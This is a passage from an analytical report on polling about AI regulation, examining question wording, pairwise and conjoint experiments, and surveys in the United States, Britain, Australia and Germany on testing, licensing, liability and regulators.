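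Another group could read the claim about startup fines, followed by the fact that the bill covered only models costing over $100 million. This would show whether the correction reverses the claim's effect, which matters because voters in a real campaign may hear both. The pollster could also randomize whether respondents see "neutral" or "not sure" to measure the effect of the answer options.

Existing experiments on AI rules have tested narrower or different questions. Lundgren and Tallberg randomly varied the content of proposals, so they measured what people want in a policy more than how people respond to different descriptions of the same policy. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* describes an October 2025 project in which 202 people from across the country and 52 from Colorado deliberated on proposals in Colorado's AI law. The lab compared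 the results with control groups, which helps measure the effect of deliberation but not of wording.

TechNet ran a true wording experiment when it tested naming California and Texas instead of "individual states", but it changed only a few words. By contrast, the Chamber and AIPI gave voters almost entirely different descriptions of SB 1047.

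## Which measures people choose when measures compete

When California's legislators weakened SB 1047, they had to decide which provisions to keep. Polls that ask about one measure at a time are little help with such decisions, because respondents can approve of every measure without choosing among them.

Suppose 55 of 100 voters approve of both measure A and measure B, 25 approve only of A, and 20 approve only of B. Approval is then 80% for A and 75% for B. But if everyone who approves of both prefers B, B would beat A by 75 to 25 in a direct choice.

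In early 2026, Fathom asked about policies to help workers through the changes AI brings. Every policy had majority support, from 84% for retraining programs to 71% for a public fund that would share the wealth AI creates. Fathom concluded that people wanted some kind of intervention and had no clear favorite.

Pollsters can learn more by asking respondents to choose between whole approaches or compare measures in pairs, or by randomly varying the contents of hypothetical proposals.

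### Mandatory standards, a ban or no regulation

In June 2026, the AI Policy Institute described three approaches to likely voters and asked them to choose between each possible pair:

- **Mandatory standards:** companies would have to put safety measures on their most advanced models, including guardrails to keep AI from helping to create bioweapons or evading human control.
- **A ban:** building systems more powerful than today's would be illegal until further research proved them safe.
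- **No regulation:** neither AI systems nor their producers would face new requirements, and users would bear "all responsibility for illegal activity".

The table gives the share for the first option in each pair, then the share for the second.

| Choice | All | Democrats | Republicans | Independents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standards or no regulation | 78–8 | 82–7 | 77–9 | 74–8 |
| Standards or a ban | 66–21 | 64–26 | 69–18 | 66–19 |
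| A ban or no regulation | 63–17 | 73–11 | 56–24 | 60–17 |

Democrats, Republicans and independents each preferred mandatory standards to every other option in one-on-one comparisons, which makes them what voting theorists call a Condorcet winner. All three groups put the ban second.

The 63% support for the ban over no regulation is a poor measure of how many people want a ban. When the alternative was standards, 21% of voters chose the ban, so at least two thirds of its original supporters (42% of all voters) did not choose it over standards. The AI Policy Institute also concludes that most of the original supporters were rejecting the unregulated alternative.

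In the same survey, 82% agreed that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can show they can control it. At least 61% of voters must have agreed with that but not chosen the ban over standards. They may see no conflict between the two answers, because the ban would cover anything more powerful than today's systems, including the next version of an ordinary chatbot.

Someone who favors a ban could object that the standards option described guardrails that prevent disasters, when nobody has shown that companies can build guardrails that reliable. Voters might choose differently if they read that the standards could fail.

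The "no regulation" option was also unusually harsh because it made users bear all responsibility, which would arguably protect AI developers more than current law does. About seven in ten voters want developers to be liable for harm, so many opponents of new rules may have rejected the option for that reason alone. In the same survey, between 19% and 24% chose lighter approaches such as voluntary review or company-led standards. That range is a better estimate than 8% of the share who want little regulation.

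### Data centers with and without safeguards

Answers to the institute's questions about local data centers, the buildings full of computers that train and run AI, follow the same pattern. Voters chose a ban over data centers with no AI-specific rules by 57% to 21%, but they chose data centers with AI guardrails over the same ban by 47% to 38%.

The guardrails covered safety, security, transparency and help for displaced workers, but not local complaints about electricity bills, water or noise. At least 19% of voters still dropped the ban in favor of the guardrails, so these voters probably objected more to unregulated AI than to data centers themselves.

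Guardrails led the ban by only 9 points, barely more than the lead's margin of error of about 8. Nearly all of the lead came from Republicans, who preferred guardrails by 54% to 29%. Democrats split evenly at 44% each, and independents split 42% to 41%.

The AI Policy Institute reports that 72% of Democrats accept a local data center with guardrails. The only other option in the question was a data center without AI rules, so Democrats who wanted no data center could not say so.

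### When two safeguards compete

Fathom's survey, for which Forbes Tate Partners interviewed 2,036 people online, had a similar result on testing. Axios reports that 90% called it important to verify that AI products for children are safe before anyone uses them. But Fathom says the public was split when the alternative was faster release with ongoing monitoring. Fathom promotes independent verification, so it had no obvious reason to exaggerate this split.

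Mentioning a drawback had much less effect, since 86% still rated verification in general as important even if it slows innovation. Offering another safeguard may reduce support for pre-release testing more than warning about slower progress. The comparison is loose, since one question was about children's products and the other about AI generally. Still, polls on testing have mostly offered voluntary review or light oversight as the alternative, and a company opposing a testing law would be wise to offer monitoring instead.

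### Ranking principles in pairs

In the Future of Life Institute's February 2026 survey, reported in *AI Principles*, likely voters compared 33 principles. They saw two at a time, apparently drawn at random, and picked the one they supported more. They also rated each principle separately on a scale from "strongly agree" to "strongly disagree".

| Principle | Agree | Pairings won |
|---|---|---|
| Companies must not exploit children through emotional attachment to AI | 77% | 69% |
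| Operators must be able to shut powerful systems down promptly | 83% | 60% |
| Criminal penalties for executives in the worst cases | 77% | 60% |
| Liability for developers and deployers | 73% | 54% |
| Review before development, with independent oversight | 77% | 51% |
| Independent safety standards and rigorous oversight | 72% | 46% |
| Safety testing of chatbots before release, as for drugs | 74% | 46% |
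| No superintelligence until scientists agree it is safe and the public supports it | 69% | 43% |
| No undue influence for AI companies over their own rules | 72% | 33% |

Independent safety standards had 72% approval but lost most of their pairings. Every pairing has one winner and one loser, so the average principle wins about half the time, however popular the principles are overall. If everyone approved of three principles and ranked them in the same order, the last would have 100% approval and lose every pairing. Agreement ranged only from 66% to 85% across the 33 principles, but 17 of them won less than half their pairings.

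Pairings also avoid relying on ratings, which may depend on where a measure appears in the list. Voters twice rated the statement that companies must represent their systems' capabilities and limitations honestly. Agreement fell from 83% near the start of the list to 76% near the end, and disagreement rose from 3% to 11%. The drop in agreement is larger than the margin of error, which would be at most about 6 points. Respondents probably became tired or irritable. Shutdown mechanisms came early in the list and liability came late, so their positions may explain much of the 10-point gap in their approval.

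Small differences in the ranking mean little, however. The published results don't show how many pairs each person judged. If it was ten, each principle came up about 600 times, and the margin of error on its share of wins is roughly 6 points. So child protection's 23-point lead over independent standards is reliable, but liability's 3-point lead over review before development could be due to chance.

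A principle's share of wins is an average across its pairings with all the others, so it can't show which of two particular principles people would choose. Liability won more pairings than independent standards or chatbot testing, but when AIPI asked Californians to choose during the debate on SB 1047, they clearly preferred enforcing standards before any harm to punishing companies afterward.

The list also mixes goals with ways of achieving them. Protecting children is a goal, and testing chatbots is one way to pursue it. Someone who picks the goal may well want the testing too, so testing's low rank is no reason to drop it from a bill. Legislators would learn more from a ranking of only methods, such as testing, audits and liability, that aim to prevent the same harm.

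### How a conjoint experiment works

Lundgren and Tallberg used a conjoint experiment, in which people choose between invented proposals whose features vary at random. The usual measure of a feature's influence is the average marginal component effect, which is the average change in the chance that people choose a proposal when that feature changes, taken over all combinations of the other features.

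Suppose proposals have two features, their purpose and who writes the rules, and respondents choose them at these rates:

| | Government writes the rules | Companies write the rules |
|---|---|---|
| Safety first | 58% | 54% |
| Innovation first | 46% | 42% |

Putting safety first adds 12 points whether the government writes the rules (58 − 46) or companies do (54 − 42). Having the government write the rules instead of companies adds 4 points whether safety comes first (58 − 54) or not (46 − 42). The average effect of putting safety first is therefore three times as large.

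### The seven-country experiment

Lundgren and Tallberg recruited their 14,239 respondents from online panels in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States. Each proposal aimed to strengthen either people's safety or technological innovation, was written by either government authorities or technology firms, and applied at either the national or the international level.

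Respondents judged nine pairs of proposals, three each on AI in the workplace, policing and warfare. Before each set, they read a short description of benefits and risks. They chose one proposal from each pair and rated both from 1 to 7.

The table shows the average effect of each feature on the chance of being chosen, in percentage points.

| | Safety instead of innovation | Government instead of firms | International instead of national |
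|---|---|---|---|
| All seven countries | +12.5 | +2.9 | +2.9 |
| United States | +16.8 | +2.8 | +0.4 |
| United Kingdom | +22.2 | +5.2 | +3.4 |
| Germany | +21.0 | +5.7 | +4.2 |
| South Africa | +14.2 | −3.0 | +7.0 |
| Brazil | +9.3 | −2.6 | +4.6 |
| India | +3.0 | +1.6 | +5.4 |
| China | +1.3 | +10.5 | −4.0 |

Chance could explain the safety effects in China and India, the government effects in India and South Africa, and the international-rules effect in the United States.

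The 16.8-point effect understates Americans' preference for safety over innovation because it includes pairs in which both proposals had the same purpose. Purpose could not influence the choice in those pairs, which made up about 43% of the total. In the other 57%, the gap between safety and innovation proposals must have been about 29 points (16.8 divided by 0.57), so Americans chose the safety proposal roughly 65% of the time and the innovation proposal 35%.

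That is still well below the 80% who chose protecting the public over promoting innovation in the May 2026 Fox News poll. Careless answers probably explain some of the difference, since 43% of the Americans in the experiment failed a deliberately difficult attention check. People who passed had slightly stronger preferences, but the overall findings hardly changed. Some respondents may also have chosen a proposal for its two other features.

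### Who writes the rules

In this experiment, Americans cared much less about who writes the rules than they do in ordinary polls. The same calculation implies that they chose government-written rules over company-written ones by only about 52% to 48%, compared with 62% to 24% in the AI Policy Institute's forced-choice question.

People may judge whoever sets the standards partly by the standards they expect. A voter who reads only that companies will set the standards may assume they will be weak, but the experiment stated the purpose of every proposal. The institute's company-led option also let companies judge their own compliance, which the experiment didn't mention.

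When the American effects are added up, company-written national rules that put safety first have an estimated 57% chance of being chosen, compared with 43% for government-written national rules that put innovation first. Many people would apparently accept company-written rules if they believed the rules were about safety, though in real politics they would have to rely on the company's word for that.

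The effect of government authorship also varied with the kind of AI. Across the seven countries, it added 4.6 points for AI in policing and 3.4 in warfare, but only 0.6 in the workplace, which could be chance. None of the three settings was about frontier models, so the effect for rules on those models could be larger or smaller.

Preferences also differ by social position. People with high education, high incomes and managerial or professional jobs gave safety about 8.5 points less weight, and government authorship about 8.6 points more, than people with none of these advantages. Lawmakers and their advisers mostly belong to the more advantaged group, so their instincts may be a poor guide to what the public wants from a rule.

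### National or international rules

The near-zero American effect for international rules fits other evidence that the public is divided. In Fathom's survey, 83% supported slowing the development of artificial general intelligence (AI that could match people at most intellectual work) until its risks are better understood. But only 49% preferred international coordination on it, while 41% wanted the United States to keep full control of its own path. Axios reports that support for international cooperation fell from 47% to 34% when it required the United States to cede control.

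A milder version had somewhat more support. In the AI Policy Institute's survey, 55% of respondents supported working with other countries on shared safety standards and 26% opposed it, after reading that such agreements could constrain American companies while China continued without restrictions. This was the least popular of the measures that respondents could support or oppose.

### Features that no experiment has compared

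Lundgren and Tallberg measured how people weigh broad aims, so their results can't show how people would rank testing, licensing and liability. There appears to be no published conjoint experiment in which Americans compared those measures for frontier models or weighed them against a price.

A British project addresses cost more directly, though for a very different use of AI. In *Public Attitudes Towards AI in Children's Social Care*, Gibbons (2025) registered a plan for a conjoint experiment that would estimate how much people are willing to pay for safeguards and whether the amount depends on their trust in social workers and institutions.

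An American version could vary the price along with who tests a model, whether a failed test stops its release, and whether developers must pay for harm they took reasonable care to prevent. It wouldn't need a very large sample, because each person judges several pairs. Lundgren and Tallberg surveyed 2,012 Americans and estimated the effect of safety with a margin of error of about 1.5 points. With 1,000 respondents and the same number of pairs per person, the margin would be about 2 points for any feature with two versions.

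## Support for the same measures outside the United States

Pollsters in Britain, Australia and Germany have asked about many of the same measures as American pollsters, and most found support at least as high. Nearly all of their respondents were judging rules that didn't exist yet, which makes their answers easier to compare with those of Americans. Britain and Australia had no law on frontier models at the time, and the German survey dates from June 2023, when the European Union's AI Act was still a proposal. People often approve of an existing rule because they are used to it, so the same answers would mean less in a country that already had such a law.

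### Power to stop a product in Britain

The British survey with the strongest method is the Ada Lovelace Institute's *How do people feel about AI?* (2025), conducted with the Alan Turing Institute. 3,513 UK residents from a probability-based panel took part between October 25 and November 24, 2024. Eighty-eight percent said it was important for the government or regulators, and not just private companies, to have the power to stop the use of an AI product that poses a risk of serious harm.

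At the time, British regulators could restrict the sale of AI products only in narrow areas such as medical devices. Nobody had a legal duty to test general-purpose models regularly for safety risks. The power that 88% wanted was therefore mostly new, though some of them may have assumed the government already had it.

In the survey's best-known result, 72% of respondents picked laws and regulations from a list of things that would make them more comfortable with AI, up from 62% two years earlier. NatCen, a research organization that worked with the two institutes, found this view across political orientations. The result is harder to interpret as support for regulation, because someone can want a law and still feel uneasy about AI, or find a law reassuring without caring much whether Parliament passes one. The earlier survey also left out Northern Ireland, and the Ada Lovelace Institute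 treats the increase as a sign of a trend rather than proof of one.

Respondents could name more than one party as most responsible for making sure people use AI safely. Fifty-eight percent chose an independent regulator and 58% chose the companies developing AI. The institute says in its summary that 58% believe "both" should be responsible, but the share who chose both could be as low as 16% (58 plus 58, less 100).

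### Testing, proof of safety and licenses in Britain

In late 2025 the institute polled another 1,928 UK adults, this time only about regulation. *Great (public) expectations* (Parker, 2025) reports that 82% supported mandatory safety testing and 89% agreed that AI products should stay off the market until they are "proved to be safe", even if that causes delays. As in the American polls, respondents probably took this to mean that companies should be careful, since a literal demand for proof should have been less popular than testing.

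Some respondents also agreed with statements that are in tension. Thirty-eight percent said it was important to keep up with other countries on AI even if this meant lighter rules, so at least 27% must have agreed with both this and waiting for proof of safety. Acquiescence bias may have raised both figures.

Eighty-nine percent also said it was important for AI to be regulated independently. CIR Magazine's *Public support independent AI regulation* presents this as support for an independent regulator "equipped with enforcement powers", which is a stronger position.

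ControlAI, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risks, commissioned YouGov to survey 2,344 UK adults online on January 16 and 17, 2025. The first figure below comes from TIME's *The British Public Wants Stricter AI Rules Than Its Government Does*, and the others come from ControlAI's *2025 Poll Results* (2025).

| Measure | Support |
|---|---|
| A law making developers prove that systems are safe before release | 87% |
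| Mandatory testing of advanced models by the AI Safety Institute | 82% |
| Holding companies legally accountable for AI-related harm | 82% |
| Making the AI Safety Institute a regulator | 74% |
| A licensing regime | 71% |

The order of support is similar to that in the United States, with testing ahead of stronger powers for a government body. Licensing, a word American pollsters have hardly used since 2023, came last but still had supermajority support.

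These figures warrant caution because neither ControlAI nor TIME quotes the questions or gives the share opposed. TIME reports 87% support for a law requiring proof of safety, while ControlAI describes what appears to be the same 87% as support for "a safety regime for AI development", which could cover many different policies.

The AI Safety Institute, since renamed the AI Security Institute, is a government body much like CAISI. It tests companies' models before release but can't require changes. In a later survey by the research group Diffusion, 54% had no opinion of the institute, so most of the 74% were probably judging whatever description YouGov gave them.

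Britain's Labour Party promised in 2024 to bring in binding rules for the few companies developing the most powerful models. It won the election that year but had not introduced a bill by June 2026, according to *The UK AI Compass* (Stone, 2026), the report on Diffusion's survey.

### Britons want laws from a government they distrust

Diffusion's survey provides the best British evidence on compulsory oversight, because Stone publishes the full wording and respondents had to choose between two positions. YouGov conducted it with 2,911 adults in December 2025. The margin of error is 2.7 points, which implies a design effect of about 2.1. This is partly because the survey oversampled ethnic minorities and closely fought constituencies.

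Seventy-eight percent of respondents wanted the government to be able to investigate and audit major technology firms' AI systems, and to stop "risky" ones where necessary. Ten percent said Britain should trust leading AI companies to manage safety voluntarily, so that bureaucracy would not slow innovation. Another 11% were unsure. On a broader question, 85% wanted strong laws to force companies to make AI safe, while 10% preferred to trust companies to innovate responsibly.

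Yet 80% of the same respondents had little or no trust in the government's ability to control AI. At least 65% of respondents, or about three quarters of those who wanted strong laws, must therefore have wanted them while distrusting the government that would pass them. This fits the American evidence that distrust of government does little to reduce support for regulation, and it is stronger evidence than most American polls provide because the two majorities are so large that they must overlap.

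Stone overstates how quickly British opinion has moved, describing support for regulation as rising from 62% to 72% and then to 89% by late 2025. The first two figures are the shares of people who said laws would make them more comfortable, but the 89% comes from a different question and is the share who agreed that safety should come before speed.

There is also some support in Britain for caution about new AI laws. *Brits More Optimistic Than Not About AI* (2024), from the technology policy think tank ITIF, reports that 70% of respondents favored holding AI companies legally accountable for negative outcomes, but 56% thought policymakers should move cautiously in creating new laws, to avoid unintended consequences. So at least 26% held both views. They may have wanted companies to answer for harm under existing law, or Parliament to draft any new law carefully.

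### Australia

The first edition of the University of Queensland's Survey Assessing Risks from AI polled 1,141 adults from an online panel between January 18 and February 5, 2024. About nine in ten said a national government body should regulate AI, much as Australia's Therapeutic Goods Administration regulates drugs and medical devices. At least one in four chose safety audits before release as one of their top three priorities for government action on AI, though more may support such audits.

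The Australian government decided against a single AI regulator. Assistant minister Andrew Charlton said this was because AI will be part of every area of the economy, according to MLex's *Australians want safe AI they can trust, minister says* (2026). A new AI Safety Institute identifies risks, and existing agencies are supposed to deal with them.

The 2025 edition covered 933 Australians. *Australia's AI safety gap is 4,000 times bigger than you think* (Noetel, 2026) reports that nine in ten said mandatory testing of frontier systems, independent audits, incident reporting and whistleblower protection would increase their trust. Like the British question on comfort, this doesn't directly measure support for a law. It still matters to the government, which wants more people to use AI. Only a third of Australians trust AI systems, according to a University of Melbourne and KPMG survey described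 in *Study Reveals Record-Low Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence*.

The Queensland researchers also specified how long a delay would last, which American pollsters have mostly avoided doing. Eighty percent of respondents would support delaying advanced AI by 10 years to cut the risk of catastrophe from 5% to 0.5%, and Noetel reports that even a 50-year delay had majority support. Ten years is far longer than any delay a testing law would be likely to cause. But the researchers also described a large and certain benefit, which no real law could guarantee. Respondents might accept much less delay if they were told that a law would probably reduce the risk by an unknown amount.

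Support for strict rules looked lower when pollsters offered a middle option. The Safe AI Campaign, which wants enforceable rules, had Talbot Mills Research survey 2,010 adults online from January 20 to 28, 2026. The Safe AI Campaign's *Australian attitudes towards AI regulation* (2026) reports these preferences:

- **Strict rules** that limit risk, even if they slow innovation: 36%
- **A balanced approach**, with clear rules to protect people that still allow innovation: 53%
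- **Minimal rules**, letting the market decide and regulating only if issues arise: 5%

Surprisingly, 36% chose strict rules even though the balanced option offered both protection and innovation without a trade-off. Five months earlier, the figure was 28%.

Talbot Mills then asked those who chose balanced rules which way they leaned. About six in ten leaned toward strict rules. Adding their answers to the others gave 69% for strict rules, 22% for minimal rules and 9% unsure. The Safe AI Campaign says Australians "favour" the stricter approach when the balanced one is removed, but nearly half of the 69% had first chosen balanced rules. A government that passed balanced rules could satisfy many of them.

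The same survey let people choose only one party as most responsible for managing AI's risks. Thirty-eight percent chose the government and 27% chose technology companies and AI providers. Both shares are well below those in Britain, where 58% chose regulators and 58% chose companies, mainly because British respondents could choose more than one.

### Germany before the AI Act

The German federal government's press office commissioned a survey on AI in June 2023. The polling firm forsa interviewed 1,506 people aged 14 and over by telephone, using random landline and mobile numbers. In *Understanding support for AI regulation*, Cremaschi, Lee and Leonelli (2025) used a statistical model to analyze the answers and estimated support for legal requirements for AI at 90%.

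The yes-or-no question didn't specify the requirements, which could have been anything from making companies label AI-generated pictures to banning powerful models. Cremaschi and colleagues also left out people who didn't answer some of the questions, which may have raised the figure slightly.

A second question was about the EU's AI Act, which bans some uses of AI and closely supervises others that it classes as high-risk. By the model's estimates, 49% thought the planned rules were appropriate, 32% thought they were not strict enough, 11% thought they were too strict and 8% didn't know. Only about 23% had already heard of the rules. Even among people who thought the rules were too strict, 73% wanted some legal requirements.

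The German figure of 32% is much lower than the 65% to 68% of Americans who told Annenberg that their government had done too little to regulate AI. Demand for stricter rules may fall once a government has a serious proposal. But the comparison is only weak evidence of this, because the Germans were judging one planned law in 2023 and the Americans were judging their government's whole record in 2026.

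The Act began to take effect in February 2025. Germans who said yes to the first question today would partly be approving an existing law, so the 2023 figures are best read as a record of opinion before the Act took effect.

### How close the answers are to American ones

Five pairs of questions are similar enough for a rough comparison. Where the table gives two percentages, the second is the share who opposed the measure or chose the alternative.

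| Subject | Elsewhere | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Strict rules or a light touch | Australia, Safe AI Campaign: 69%–22% | AI Policy Institute, drug-style review or light-touch oversight: 68%–20% |
| Compulsory or voluntary oversight | Britain, Stone: 78%–10% | AI Policy Institute, required or voluntary review: 65%–22% |
| Proof of safety before release | Britain, TIME: 87% | Demand Progress: 76%–12% |
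| Power to stop or block a system | Britain, Ada Lovelace Institute: 88% call it important | Verasight: 80%–20% |
| A regulator like the one for drugs | Australia, 2024: about 90% | Rethink Priorities, 2023: 70%–21% |

The Australian and American results in the first row are almost identical, and in both countries the light-touch option meant acting mainly after problems appeared. The match is partly luck, because most of the Australians had first chosen a middle option that the Americans didn't have.

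Wording could explain much of the gap in the second row. The British question described the systems as risky, and its alternative was to "trust" leading AI companies, which few people do. The American alternative was to let companies decide whether the government tests their models. In the third row, 12% of the American respondents were unsure. Among the rest, 86% were in support, so the 11-point gap could come entirely from a difference in how many people said they didn't know.

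The British question on stopping a product was easier to agree with than Verasight's. Respondents were asked whether a power was important rather than whether they supported it, and the question covered products already in use. People may find withdrawing a harmful product more natural than keeping a new one off the market.

The 20-point gap on a drug-style regulator is the hardest to explain by differences in wording, since both questions used the same comparison. The Australian survey came nine months later, and its answer options may have differed. Australians may also be more comfortable with a national regulator.

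Greater trust in government probably doesn't explain the higher British figures, because distrust in Britain in 2025 was at least as high as Fox News found among American voters in 2023. But British questions often mention regulators, which people there like much more than politicians. Independent regulators had the highest net favorability of the ten institutions in Stone's survey, at +26 points. American questions more often name the federal government, which may lower support.

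Translation affects only the German survey, since the British and Australian ones were in English. Cremaschi and colleagues give its questions in English, and the German word for "requirements" may sound firmer or looser than the English one.

Some of the difference between countries may still be real. Lundgren and Tallberg used the same experimental design in each country and found a somewhat stronger preference for safety over innovation in Britain and Germany than in the United States.

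Older people tend to favor regulation more than younger people in Australia, Britain and the United States. In Australia, 31% of people under 30 preferred or leaned toward minimal rules, compared with 11% of those aged 60 and over. In Britain, adults under 45 were more likely to choose companies than a regulator as responsible for safety, while those over 55 were more likely to choose the regulator. In the AI Policy Institute's American survey, older voters were the strongest supporters of a testing law.
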